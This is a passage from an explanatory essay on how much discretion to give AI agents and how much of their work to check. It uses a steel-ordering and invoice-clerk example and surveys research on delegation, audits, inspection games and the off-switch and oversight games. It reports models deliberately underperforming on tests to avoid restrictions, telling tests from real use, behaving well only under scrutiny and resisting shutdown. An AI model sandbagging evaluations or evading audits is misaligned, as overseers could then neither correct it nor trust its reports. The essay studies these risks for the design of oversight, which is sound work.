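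The example also assumes that the agent already knows the right order. If it first has to find out, it may settle for a safe 50 tonnes without reading the forecasts. Dezső Szalay showed in 2005 that the principal can gain by forbidding the safe choice, since the agent must then learn whether a large or a small order is better. Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, find that forbidding the safe choice doesn't help in their model. The agent learns more, but this gain is smaller than the loss from removing an option that is sometimes right.

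*Delegation without Priors* (2026) drops the assumption that the principal knows how likely each situation is. An optimal rule then draws the set of permitted choices at random. If the agent's bias would be harmful, each possible set has a low default followed by a gap, so an agent that wants more than the default has to ask for much more. For the manufacturer, this would make it harder for the agent to pad a small order by a few tonnes.

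The company must also be able to keep its promise not to cut the agent's orders. When the agent orders 50 tonnes, the company can work out that 40 would have been right, and is tempted to cut the order. If the agent expects the cut, it will ask for more next time, and the company will no longer be able to tell from the orders what the agent knows.

Arve and Honryo examine a different breach, in which the agent can return with proof of what it knows and negotiate. The two sides then settle on an order of *θ* + *ab*, where *a* is the agent's bargaining weight, between 0 and 1. The agent reopens the matter whenever it can negotiate a larger order than the cap allows, and in equilibrium the permitted range shrinks to a single point. The company is worse off than with a firm cap if *a*² exceeds 1 − 4*b*/3. With a bias *b* of 0.1, that requires a bargaining weight of at least 0.93. An AI agent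 usually has much less bargaining power than a division manager, so the manufacturer should welcome proof that it needs more than 90 tonnes. But this holds only if the agent cannot forge the proof and somebody has time to read it. Arve and Honryo also find that the agent should get less discretion when the principal is available to talk more often.

### Asking for advice instead of delegating

A cautious company might ask the agent how much steel to order and then place the order itself. If the company took each answer at face value, the agent would overstate the amount by 10 tonnes. If the company subtracted 10 tonnes to compensate, the agent would overstate it by 20. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that an agent with this kind of bias can credibly give only vague advice.

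In the steel example, the most the agent can credibly report is whether the right order is below or above 30 tonnes. The company then orders 15 or 65 tonnes, the middle of each range. If the right order is exactly 30 tonnes, the agent prefers 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by lying. The average loss is 0.031, which is lower than the loss from ignoring the agent but three times the loss from letting it decide freely. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the advice is worthless.

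Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, proved more generally that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent rather than ask it for advice, unless their conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, except when the conflict is extreme. Suppose the company can reject the agent's proposal and order its usual 50 tonnes instead. When the right order is 55 tonnes, the agent wants 65. A company that realized this would reject the proposal, because 50 is closer to 55. The agent therefore has a reason to ask for even more, to make the need look greater than it is.

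Dessein's result counts against approval by someone who does not check what the agent proposes. The principal in the model holds a veto but learns nothing except the agent's proposal. A clerk who must approve every payment also holds a veto, but can add information that the agent lacked or kept back, for example by recognising a forged invoice.

Delegation has a further drawback if the agent also chooses what to learn. According to *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert with the power to decide learns which action is best for the expert and takes it, while one who has to persuade somebody else may, under some conditions, gather information equally useful to both.

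### Formal and real authority

Keeping the right to decide does not guarantee control. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal with formal authority can always overrule the agent. But if their interests are not too opposed, a principal who knows little will rubber-stamp the agent's proposal for fear of choosing something worse, which gives the agent real authority.

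Aghion and Tirole use this distinction to explain why a principal might choose to interfere less. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing manager, a person, is looking for a new steel supplier. The best supplier would earn the company $100,000, and the manager's favourite would earn it $60,000 on average. The managing director also investigates. With probability *E* she finds the best supplier and chooses it. Otherwise she accepts the manager's proposal, if he has one, which happens with probability *e*. The company's expected profit is

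$100,000 × *E* + $60,000 × (1 − *E*) × *e*.

The manager gets his favourite only if the director has found out nothing, so the more she investigates, the less reason he has to search. Suppose *e* is 0.6 when *E* is 0.2, and falls to 0.3 when *E* rises to 0.6. The director's extra work then raises expected profit from $48,800 to $67,200, a gain of $18,400. The gain would have been $25,600 if the manager had kept searching as hard as before. If the extra work costs $20,000, the director should not do it, because the cost exceeds the $18,400 gain.

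Review made the bookkeeper work harder, and Aghion and Tirole explain why the purchasing manager's case is different. In models of monitoring, both sides know in advance what misconduct looks like, and checking for it deters it. The purchasing manager's job is to discover something nobody knows yet, and if the director discovers it herself, his work has no effect.

Transferring formal authority to the manager encourages him further because the director can no longer overrule him, but he will then choose his favourite supplier even when she knows of a better one. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect principals to keep the decisions they understand well and those in which the agent's choice could seriously damage other parts of the firm. They also describe an intermediate arrangement in which the agent can act without approval but the principal can stop the project later at some cost. Fully delegating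 invoices while a clerk watches the log works this way.

A subordinate may also withhold facts that would help the principal investigate, because a well-informed principal is more likely to overrule him. In the model, this happens when their interests differ greatly.

Bester and Krähmer (2007), in *Delegation and Incentives*, object that somebody also has to carry out the chosen project, and the principal may need to choose it with the agent's effort in mind. When they add the execution stage, delegation becomes less attractive, and it is never optimal if the agent cannot be made to bear losses.

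The argument about initiative may not apply to AI agents. It depends on an agent that finds searching tiresome and does less of it when the result may not count, and a company that deploys an AI agent has no guarantee that it will respond this way. The argument about real authority applies much more easily, because it concerns what the principal knows and assumes little about the agent's motives. If the clerk cannot judge 2,000 proposed payments a month, the AI agent decides them, even though the clerk approves each one.

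### Limiting how many cases the agent can influence

A company that knows its agent's bias can calculate the right cap, but it may not know whether an AI agent is trying to help at all. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI system whose aims are either identical or opposite to the principal's.

In their example, a hospital knows that 40 of every 100 patients need a risky treatment, but not which ones. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Without further information the hospital treats nobody, since treating everybody would yield 40 − 60 = −20. It now lets the AI system see a trait that 40 of the patients have and 60 lack, and asks how the trait relates to the need for treatment.

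In the best case, the 40 patients with the trait are the ones who need treatment, and an honest system reports this. The hospital treats them and gains 40. A hostile system could instead report that none of those 40 need treatment and that two-thirds of the other 60 do. Two-thirds of 60 is 40, which matches the hospital's records, so the hospital can't detect the lie. It treats all 60 and loses 60.

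The hospital can limit the damage by choosing which trait to reveal. Suppose 25 of every 100 patients need treatment, and only one in 100 has the trait. To get the other 99 treated, the system would have to claim that at least half of them need it, and the hospital can tell from its records that this is false. The system can therefore cause at most one patient in 100 to be treated wrongly. It can also do little good, because it can identify at most one patient in 100 who needs treatment. If ten patients in 100 share the trait, both limits rise to ten.

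A principal who can tolerate only a small loss should let the system influence only a small share of cases. For the manufacturer, this might mean letting a new AI agent decide one rare class of invoices while the clerk decides the rest. A principal who weighs the best case against the worst in fixed proportions will instead trust the system either fully or not at all with a given group of cases, such as a group of patients, because both the best and worst cases change at a constant rate as the system's share grows. A principal who becomes more cautious withdraws trust one group at a time, starting with the groups in which the proportion of patients who need treatment is furthest from half.

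Fudenberg and Liang compare only the best and worst cases, and their hostile system knows everything. Their model therefore shows how bad things could get but doesn't estimate how bad they are likely to be. A merely careless system would do less harm. The hospital's protection also depends on its records, and a company that starts using an AI agent for a new kind of work may have no such records.

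Bergemann and colleagues treat uncertainty about alignment less pessimistically. They return to the model with the steel order, but let the principal know only how likely each bias is. If the bias has mean *m* and variance *v*, the best cap is

1 − √(*m*² + *v*),

provided that no possible bias exceeds the cap. An agent that is certain to over-order by 10 tonnes should get a cap of 90. One that is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 20 tonnes over-orders by the same amount on average, but should get a cap of about 86. The company cannot improve on this by asking the agent how biased it is and setting the cap accordingly, because every agent would claim to have whatever bias earned the loosest cap.

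In this model, reducing an agent's bias makes learning about that bias more valuable, and vice versa. A less biased agent gets more discretion, so uncertainty about its remaining bias matters more.

### Whether tests can sort agents

As with the forgery test, an agent can fail on purpose (AI researchers call this sandbagging), but it cannot fake a pass. Bergemann and colleagues ask whether a principal can use this fact to set better limits on an agent's discretion. In their model, a more capable agent can take larger actions, and the principal knows how an agent's bias varies with its capability.

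Suppose a weak agent can arrange orders of up to 80 tonnes and a strong one up to 100, and that the weak agent has a bias of 30 tonnes and the strong one a bias of 10. The company would like to cap the weak agent at 70 tonnes and the strong one at 90. It can do this with a test that only the strong agent is able to pass, setting the cap at 90 for an agent that passes and 70 for one that fails. The weak agent would prefer the higher cap but cannot pass, and the strong agent gains nothing by failing.

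If the biases are reversed, the company would like to hold the strong agent to 70 tonnes, while the weak one could safely order its maximum of 80. But the strong agent can fail the test on purpose to get the looser limit. The company therefore has to give both the same cap, about 78 tonnes if the two types are equally likely, and it may as well not run the test. Bergemann and colleagues prove that evaluation is futile in this sense whenever bias rises with capability. If agents of middling ability are the most biased, the best policy gives a range of them one common cap and relaxes it for agents that prove themselves highly capable.

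Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI base their conditions for releasing a model partly on the capabilities it shows in tests. If a low score means fewer restrictions, a model that anticipates this has a reason to score low. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. They also cite evidence that models can often distinguish a test from real use.

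The futility result, however, relies on strong assumptions. The agent must understand what the test is for and prefer looser limits, and the principal must have no other evidence. Researchers have had some success in exposing hidden abilities by adding small amounts of noise to a model. Fudenberg and Liang describe another proposal, by Chen and colleagues, to mix tests with real tasks so that the agent cannot tell them apart. If the agent does not recognise the tests and remembers its history imperfectly, the principal can eventually use enough of them to identify a misaligned agent or make it behave.

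The most important premise is how an agent's bias varies with its capability, and nobody knows which case holds for future AI systems. More capable systems might understand people's wishes better and follow them, or they might be better at pursuing their own aims. The test cannot settle this, because a capable agent that fails on purpose looks like a less capable one.

### Trusting an agent with some decisions or with all

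In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask what it would take to trust an agent with every decision, which they call universal delegation. They compare this with context-specific delegation, in which the principal hands over only certain kinds of decision or accepts some mistakes because the agent does better on average.

Delegating every decision to an agent is provably rational only if the principal and agent are almost perfectly aligned. Suppose the principal learns exactly what the agent believes and wants but would still disagree with it about some pair of options. Then some decision depends on that disagreement, and the principal would do better to make that decision personally.

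A principal can give an agent a narrower mandate even if she would disagree with some of its decisions. In one example, the principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and someone will offer her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. She does not yet know the price. Her agent always puts the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She believes these forecasts are far too timid, and that it always rains when the agent says 60% and never when it says 40%. If the ticket costs 50 cents, she expects to break even by deciding herself, but she expects the agent to earn her 25 cents on average, because it will buy only when it is going to rain. If the ticket costs 90 cents, the agent will never buy it, although she would want it to whenever it reported 60%. She still loses nothing by delegating, because she wouldn't have bought the ticket at that price either.

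Another example shows how much misalignment a principal can tolerate. A box contains −$5, $3 or $8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it closed. Opening it is worth $2 on average, so she would open it. Before deciding, Bob learns one amount that the box does not contain. If he shared her aims, he would leave the box closed after ruling out $8, and Alice would average $2.33. But Bob values opening the box at either $4 more or $3 less than she does, whatever it contains. Delegating to him would bring her only about $1.92, less than the $2 she gets on her own, so she should decide herself. If his valuation differed from hers by only 50 cents, he would make the same choices as a perfectly aligned agent, and she should delegate.

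The steel example leaves out what Herrmann and colleagues call reach. An agent may be able to act where the principal cannot, so delegating can change which decisions arise. If Bob has access to better boxes than Alice, she may gain by using him even if he keeps part of the proceeds. But he may also have access to much worse ones. An AI agent's record on the clerk's old invoices is weak evidence of what it will do when it can negotiate with a thousand suppliers at once.

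The theorem on universal delegation covers every decision anyone could construct, including ones designed to expose a tiny difference in values. No real mandate is that broad, so the theorem does not show that a wide but limited mandate requires near-perfect alignment. The required alignment depends on which decisions are likely to come up and how much is at stake in them. Herrmann and colleagues recommend estimating this but do not say how to do it for a real system.

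### How much the principal has to know

All of these models assume a highly rational principal. Herrmann and colleagues assume that both principal and agent calculate probability and value perfectly, and concede that this is rarely true in practice, particularly for AI systems built on neural networks. They defend the assumption as a benchmark, arguing that if universal delegation is difficult with a transparent and rational agent, it can only be harder with an opaque one. That argument is reasonable for the agent, but a principal who misjudges the agent is a separate problem, because they may delegate when the theory recommends against it.

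The steel example illustrates how much a company can lose by misjudging the agent's bias. Suppose the company believes the bias is 0.1 and sets the cap at 0.9. If the bias is really 0.3, it loses 0.063, which is more than the 0.054 it would lose under the right cap but less than the 0.083 it would lose by deciding alone. If the bias is 0.5, it loses 0.142, much more than by deciding alone. Delegating with a cap of 0.9 is better than deciding alone as long as the true bias is below about 0.35. If the agent is biased towards ordering too little, a cap doesn't help, and the company needs a minimum order instead.

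Finding the best set of actions to permit can also be too hard for any realistic principal. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) cites a proof that the problem is computationally hard in general. The same research found that, under one condition on the agent's bias, a simple threshold achieves at least half of what the best possible rule would. This is somewhat reassuring for a company that can only set a payment limit, but half of the best result may still be worse than not delegating.

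### The dispute over superintelligent AI

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies publicly argued about delegating nearly all decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees expect people to eventually hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think people should do so in many cases. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society and Sam Altman of OpenAI against losing "agency and control".

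Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). A follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), described him as accusing his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. The Straits Times noted that he had not addressed his own earlier remarks on the subject.

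Castro separates the question of whether machines should govern people from the question of whether they should take on more of the work and decisions that people handle now. Herrmann and colleagues draw a similar distinction. An AI system that governs a society would face an enormous range of decisions, including many that nobody has foreseen, and its reach would exceed that of any human government. A principal would need to be confident that the system was very closely aligned before agreeing to that. A system that drives a car or writes software needs only to do that job better than the alternative, after allowing for its mistakes.

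The framework is less helpful on Amodei's stated reason for keeping people in charge. In the post that Castro quotes, he argued that no gain in efficiency or security justifies giving up legitimacy or self-determination. That objection would apply even to a perfectly aligned system. Herrmann and colleagues would see nothing wrong with delegating everything to such a system if its beliefs also deserved complete trust, because their principal cares only about outcomes. One could count self-determination as an outcome, but no agent could deliver it by deciding on people's behalf.

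The distinction also assumes that somebody decides how far delegation goes. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the company's codebase in September 2026. A firm can reach a figure like that by delegating tasks one at a time, each for good reasons, without ever asking whether it would trust the system with all of them together, and a society has no single principal who could ask this.

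Whether testing could ever justify a handover depends on the sandbagging result's premise about how alignment changes as AI systems grow more capable. Someone who expects alignment to improve can hope to identify a trustworthy superintelligence by testing it, but someone who expects it to worsen must assume that a dangerous system would pass whichever tests gave it more freedom and fail the rest.

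## How much of an agent's work to check

Caps and permissions limit what an agent may do, but the agent can still make mistakes within those limits. The principal therefore has to decide how many of the agent's actions to check.

### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth doing if it costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent:

cost of review < error rate × chance of catching an error × harm avoided.

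The manufacturer's clerk takes three minutes to review an invoice and costs $40 an hour, so each review costs $2. If an error costs $500 and the clerk catches 80% of errors, review saves money only when the error rate exceeds 2 / (0.8 × 500) = 0.5%, or one invoice in 200.

Reviewing all 2,000 of the month's invoices costs $4,000. The review saves $16,000 if the AI agent gets 2% of them wrong, but only $800 if it gets 0.1% wrong.

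The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave manufacturers a similar rule in 1986. He divided the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one (Michel Baudin's blog, 2017). If the share of defective pieces is above this ratio, the factory should inspect every piece, and otherwise none. The rule is all-or-nothing because it treats every piece as equally likely to be defective. A company that can tell risky invoices from safe ones should apply the rule to each group separately. It might review every first invoice from a new supplier and none of the monthly rent bills.

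The company also has to measure the agent's error rate before the clerk makes corrections. If the agent gets 2% of invoices wrong and the clerk catches 80% of those, only 0.4% of payments are wrong. A manager who looks only at payments would see a rate below the 0.5% threshold and might cancel the review. Wrong payments would then rise fivefold, to 2%. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this problem masking and recommends judging an agent by its uncorrected work.

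Azevedo also gives a formula for how much review a quality target requires. If the agent is right with probability *s*, the reviewer catches a share *c* of errors and the target is *t*, the reviewer must see at least

(*t* − *s*) / ((1 − *s*) × *c*)

of the work. To get 99.5% of payments right with an agent that is right 98% of the time, the clerk would have to review 94% of invoices. Even reviewing all of them would achieve only 99.6%.

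### Rare errors that cost a great deal

Checking looks more wasteful as an agent becomes more reliable. For example, at an error rate of 0.1%, a $2 review prevents an average of 40 cents of harm.

Now suppose that one invoice in 100,000 also leads to an error costing $1 million, such as sending a large supplier's payments to a fraudster. If the clerk would catch 80% of these errors too, each review prevents another 0.00001 × 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $8 of harm on average, which brings the total value of the $2 review to $8.40.

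The company probably couldn't learn this from its records. It handles 24,000 invoices a year, so it has a 79% chance of going a year without such an error. In a year without one, the review costs $48,000 and saves about $9,600. A manager who cancelled the review would have about an even chance of going three years without such an error, and the decision would look prudent during that time.

The review is justified if the rare error occurs more than once in 500,000 invoices. To be 95% confident that the error is rarer than that, the company would need to process about 1.5 million invoices without it occurring, which would take more than 60 years. A developer or insurer could find out sooner by pooling the records of many companies that use the agent in similar ways.

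The $8 figure also assumes that the clerk will recognise an error they may never have seen before. If they caught only 10% of the million-dollar errors, the review would be worth $1.40 and would no longer pay for itself. Experiments on human overseers could test whether reviewers stay alert through years of correct work.

Limiting the harm an error can do often takes less work than looking for the error. Bradshaw (2026), in *AI Agent Delegation Is a Checking Problem, Not a Capability Problem*, argues that when a wrong result triggers a payment or deletes a record, the harm to consider is that of "the worst thing the agent could have touched". A payment limit at the bank would let the clerk concentrate on the large payments, but it wouldn't prevent harms such as a leak of suppliers' data.

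### Checking to correct and checking to deter

The clerk's review corrects errors before the money goes out. Checks can also deter misconduct, as the review of the freelance bookkeeper's work did. Suppose the bookkeeper saves $10 worth of time by skipping a check, and loses $100 if an audit reveals it. If the company audits slightly more than one invoice in ten, her expected loss exceeds $10 and she has no reason to skip the check. If the auditor notices only 80% of skipped checks, the company must audit more than one in eight. This reasoning comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 analysed crime as a choice that weighs the gain against the likelihood and severity of punishment.

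An audit meant to deter an employee from cheating can take place weeks later and need not cover the invoice she was tempted to cheat on, because she doesn't know in advance which ones the company will audit. A check meant to correct errors must cover the invoices that contain them, so auditing one invoice in ten at random leaves at least nine in ten errors undiscovered.

Checking work after it is done can change later conduct. Feinstein found in *Congress in the Administrative State* that infractions by US government agencies were 18.5% less likely to recur if Congress held a hearing about them. But Congress chooses which infractions to examine, so the hearings may not account for the whole difference.

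*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's reasoning to AI agents, treating the training update as the penalty because an agent can't be fined. When an auditor catches a bad answer, the update makes similar answers less likely. A developer who audits a sample of answers during training can therefore change the model's behavior on work that nobody audits.

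The manufacturer usually cannot retrain the model, and its audits don't change what the agent does next unless somebody acts on the findings. The manufacturer therefore needs corrective checks wherever a single error would be expensive, but it can still use audits to decide whether to keep the agent. Suppose a software update raises the error rate from 0.1% to 5%. A clerk who reviews a random 10% of each day's invoices has an 87% chance of finding an error within a week. If the clerk waits until the end of the month to review them, the agent will have made about 100 errors costing $50,000. Audits can also give the developer a reason to prevent errors if its contract makes it pay for the ones they reveal.

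### The inspection game

The company may stop auditing once the audits have worked. Suppose each audit of the bookkeeper costs $2, and catching a skipped check saves the company $40. If the company always audits, she never skips a check, so the audits find nothing and the company stops paying for them. She then starts skipping checks, and auditing is worth the money again.

Economists call this an inspection game. In its only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, both sides choose at random. The company audits 10% of invoices, so that the expected penalty for skipping a check (0.1 × $100) equals the worker's $10 gain from skipping it. The worker skips the check on 5% of invoices, so that the expected saving from an audit (0.05 × $40) equals the audit's $2 cost.

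In this equilibrium, doubling the penalty to $200 leads the company to audit half as often, and the bookkeeper still skips 5% of checks. Agarwal and colleagues likewise find that heavier penalties for an AI model weaken the incentive to audit it. Halving the cost of an audit, however, reduces the skipped checks to 2.5%. If each false alarm, meaning an audit of an honest invoice, cost the company another $10 in delays and bad feeling, the bookkeeper would skip 24% of checks.

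If the company can commit to auditing slightly more than 10% of invoices whatever happens, the bookkeeper never skips a check, and the company spends about 20 cents per invoice on audits. Without the commitment, it loses an average of $2 per invoice. A manager who never finds anything wrong will be tempted to stop auditing, but a program can keep holding the same share of invoices for review.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) gives the example of a firm that commits to inspecting a random 10% of the code that has passed a first check. The principal in that model also sets the agent's pay, and the paper proves that no best contract exists, because the principal can always do slightly better with one that pays a larger sum less often. In practice, the principal's limited budget and the agent's dislike of risk limit how far this can go.

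Random selection matters because predictable audits deter misconduct only where people expect them. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends combining random audits with ones triggered by warning signs, so that AI agents do not learn to behave well only under scrutiny. Even if random audits do not change the agent's behavior, they give the company an unbiased estimate of the agent's error rate.

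The equilibrium is not generally stable when both sides learn gradually, as AI models do in training. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used a program that kept adjusting the rewards of two models, one that wrote code and an auditor that checked it. This reduced confident wrong answers by 52% compared with their best alternative. On a separate programming benchmark, the reduction was 32% compared with fixed rewards. When they trained the code-writing model without an auditor, it ended up declining almost every problem. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on programming problems, where it is relatively easy to tell whether an answer is right.

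### Police patrols and fire alarms

A principal can also rely on other people to notice trouble. In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for the US Congress to oversee government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for misconduct themselves, for example by reading documents and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, then wait for complaints.

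McCubbins argues in *Abdication or Delegation?* that politicians prefer fire alarms because other people do most of the monitoring, the complaints concern things voters care about, and legislators can take credit for fixing the problems. Legislators also don't need to master the technical details of an agency's work. Magazinnik writes in *The Bureaucracy* that McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that agencies are in fact highly accountable to Congress.

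In the US, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 makes these alarms easier to raise. An agency must announce that it is considering a new policy, invite comments and respond to the evidence it receives, so the people affected can object before it decides.

An alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it. McCubbins acknowledges that Congress usually needs new legislation to overturn an agency's decision, so the agency may be safe if it pleases one chamber or the president. The system also neglects people who don't complain, and McCubbins notes that this does legislators little political harm. Magazinnik discusses the political scientist Rachel Potter's objection that agencies can use the procedures to their own advantage. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a field split between scholars who equate delegation with abdication and scholars who assume that oversight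 is sufficient.

A supplier will complain if the manufacturer's AI agent pays too little, but may keep quiet if it makes the same payment twice. The clerk should therefore spend more time looking for overpayments than underpayments.

The company can also create alarms. Whenever the agent receives new bank details for a supplier, the company could notify the supplier's existing contact and wait two days before paying into the new account. Like the notice that an agency must give, this lets the person affected object in time. A company could also tell people when an AI agent has made a decision about them and give them a human contact who can reverse it. Alarms work less well for people who cannot tell that they have been harmed. For example, a job applicant rejected by a screening program seldom learns how it ranked the others.

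### When the agent decides whether to ask

Another option is to let the agent choose which actions a person should review. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent would want to do this. In its model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows how good the action would be for her. The robot has only an estimate, but its goal is to do whatever is best for her.

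Suppose an AI agent is deciding whether to pay an invoice early to get a discount. It estimates a 70% chance that paying early would gain the company $100 and a 30% chance that it would lose the company $100. Paying without asking anyone is worth $40 on average, and doing nothing is worth $0. If the agent first asks a clerk who knows the answer, it can pay only when the company would gain, which is worth $70 on average. Asking is therefore worth $30 more than paying without asking.

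Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the human always decides correctly, the robot never loses by asking, and it strictly gains if it is unsure whether the action would turn out good or bad. The gain shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain.

The result changes if the clerk makes mistakes. If the clerk is wrong with probability *e*, asking is worth 70 − 100*e* dollars, so the agent should ask only if the clerk is wrong less than 30% of the time. An agent that is 99% sure the payment is a good idea should ask only if the clerk is wrong less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

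For a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², they show that the advantage of asking is

Δ = *σ*² × E[π′(*U*)] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*).

Here *U* is the action's true value and π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows it. The average slope E[π′(*U*)] measures how closely her decisions follow the true value. Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. If she decides at random, the slope is zero and the robot gains nothing by asking.

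An overconfident agent is therefore hard to correct, but one made as uncertain as possible would be of little use. In the model, the agent is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

The model also leaves out the cost of the clerk's time. When the agent is 99% sure, asking a clerk who never makes mistakes prevents an average loss of $1, which is less than the $2 cost of the review. The company's rule for reviewing invoices uses the same calculation, but here the error rate is the agent's own estimate, so a company that lets the agent decide when to ask is relying on that estimate.

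The most important assumption is that the robot wants what is best for the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see no inherent conflict of interest between them, only a reward that designers could not fully specify. An agent that has learned some other goal gains nothing useful from the human's answer, so under the theorem it has no reason to ask. The theorem also assumes that the human is the only source of information about the action's value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the situation as a game in which chance selects this value and only the human sees it. Later research found that even an aligned agent may resist being switched off if it and the human have different private information.

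### Training an agent to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of decisions. At each step, an existing AI agent proposes an action. A control layer then chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", and at the same time a human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change the action only if the control layer asks and the human oversees. If the control layer plays, nobody can stop the action, so safety depends on whether it asks.

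They prove that if the agent gains by playing instead of asking, the human cannot be worse off as a result. This requires two assumptions:

- The game has a "potential", a single score that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy.
- The human gets no separate benefit from being asked more often.

The agent's payoff equals the score plus a term that depends only on the human's strategy, so if the agent gains by playing, the score must have risen. The human's payoff equals the same score plus a term that depends only on the agent's strategy. Under the second assumption that term cannot fall, so the human's payoff rises too.

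Giving the agent and the human the same reward is the simplest way to satisfy both assumptions, but it makes the theorem nearly trivial, since anything that helps one helps the other. Overman and Bayati treat the assumptions as requirements for designers to meet. Their shared reward penalizes unsafe actions and subtracts a small amount for asking and overseeing, so a designer needs to know which actions are unsafe but not what the original agent's goals are.

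The guarantee is weaker if each player's reward differs slightly from the shared one. If the difference is at most *κ* per step, the human can lose up to 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*) when the agent gains by playing, where the discount factor *γ* is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current one. At the common value of *γ* = 0.99, that limit is 400*κ*, so even a small conflict of interest can leave the human with little protection.

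Overman and Bayati first tested the approach on a simulated grid with lava that the original agent had not been trained to avoid. The human could recognise danger but not the best route, and corrected the agent by choosing a random safe move. After training, the agent reached its goal without entering the lava, and both players intervened at 28% of steps.

They then tested 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant received incomplete instructions, such as a request to place a trade that did not specify an amount. A language model played the human. In scenarios held back from training, the control layer asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. This shows that language models can learn to ask selectively when designers have labelled the risks and set the penalties. It is weaker evidence about real overseers, or about a million-dollar error that nobody has labelled.

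### Sorting tasks by how easy they are to check and undo

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind list 11 features of a task that a principal should consider before delegating it. Several correspond to parts of the review rule. Verifiability, meaning how easily someone can confirm the result, affects the cost of a review and the chance of catching an error. Criticality and reversibility affect the harm from an error, and uncertainty affects the error rate. Subjective tasks, such as designing an appealing logo, are hard to verify because success depends on taste, so a person has to give repeated feedback.

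Bradshaw contrasts two tasks that take very different amounts of effort to check. An AI agent that compares a supplier's prices with a contract can cite a clause for each change, which a person can confirm quickly. Someone checking a summary of customer feedback has to read the feedback, which is the work they wanted to avoid. Fully reviewing an invoice likewise takes a clerk as long as processing it.

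Bradshaw recommends requiring evidence that the agent cannot produce by assertion alone, such as the source and line number of each figure. If this cut the clerk's review from three minutes to 30 seconds and the clerk still caught 80% of errors, the review would cost 33 cents and save more than it cost at any error rate above about 0.08%.

For the manufacturer, verifiability and reversibility suggest a different check for each kind of task:

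| Task | Easy to check? | Easy to undo? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning invoices to budgets | Yes | Yes | Random audit afterwards |
| Paying into a new bank account | Yes, by phoning the supplier | No | Approval before every payment |
| Summarising suppliers' complaints | No | Yes, until someone acts on it | Occasional comparison with the originals |
| Ending a supply contract | No | No | A person decides |

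Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. Otherwise, the principal should divide the task until each part can be tested, which they call "contract-first decomposition". This suits software, where developers can test components separately, but correct parts don't guarantee a good decision. An agent could correctly compare prices, delivery times and notice periods, and still recommend ending a contract that protects the manufacturer from depending on a single supplier.

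They also suggest exempting short, predictable, low-stakes tasks from elaborate checks that would cost more than the tasks are worth. The company should judge the stakes by the worst thing the agent could do during the task, because an invoice that leads to a $1 million loss may look routine.

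## Whether human overseers do the checking

The calculations for reviewing invoices assumed that a clerk reads each one and catches 80% of errors. But the clerk is also an agent, and the company cannot see how carefully the clerk reads, because the log records the same approval whether the clerk spent three minutes checking or three seconds.

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz raised this problem in a 1972 article on why firms exist. When two people load a truck together, nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each of them worked, so a third person has to watch. They asked who would then monitor the monitor, and answered that the monitor should keep whatever the team earns after paying everyone else, because a lazy monitor would then lose money. The owner of a small shop who approves her own payments is in this position, but an employed clerk usually isn't, since the clerk's wage stays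 the same when the company pays a forged invoice.

### Why a better AI agent may get less checking

Suppose that reading an invoice properly costs the clerk 50 cents' worth of trouble. Every missed error eventually comes to light and costs the clerk $50 in lost bonuses. Reading catches 80% of errors and clicking "approve" catches none, so the clerk reads only if

error rate × 0.8 × $50 ≥ $0.50,

which requires an error rate of at least 1.25%. The company loses $500 per error and pays $2 per review, so it wants the clerk to read at any error rate above 0.5%.

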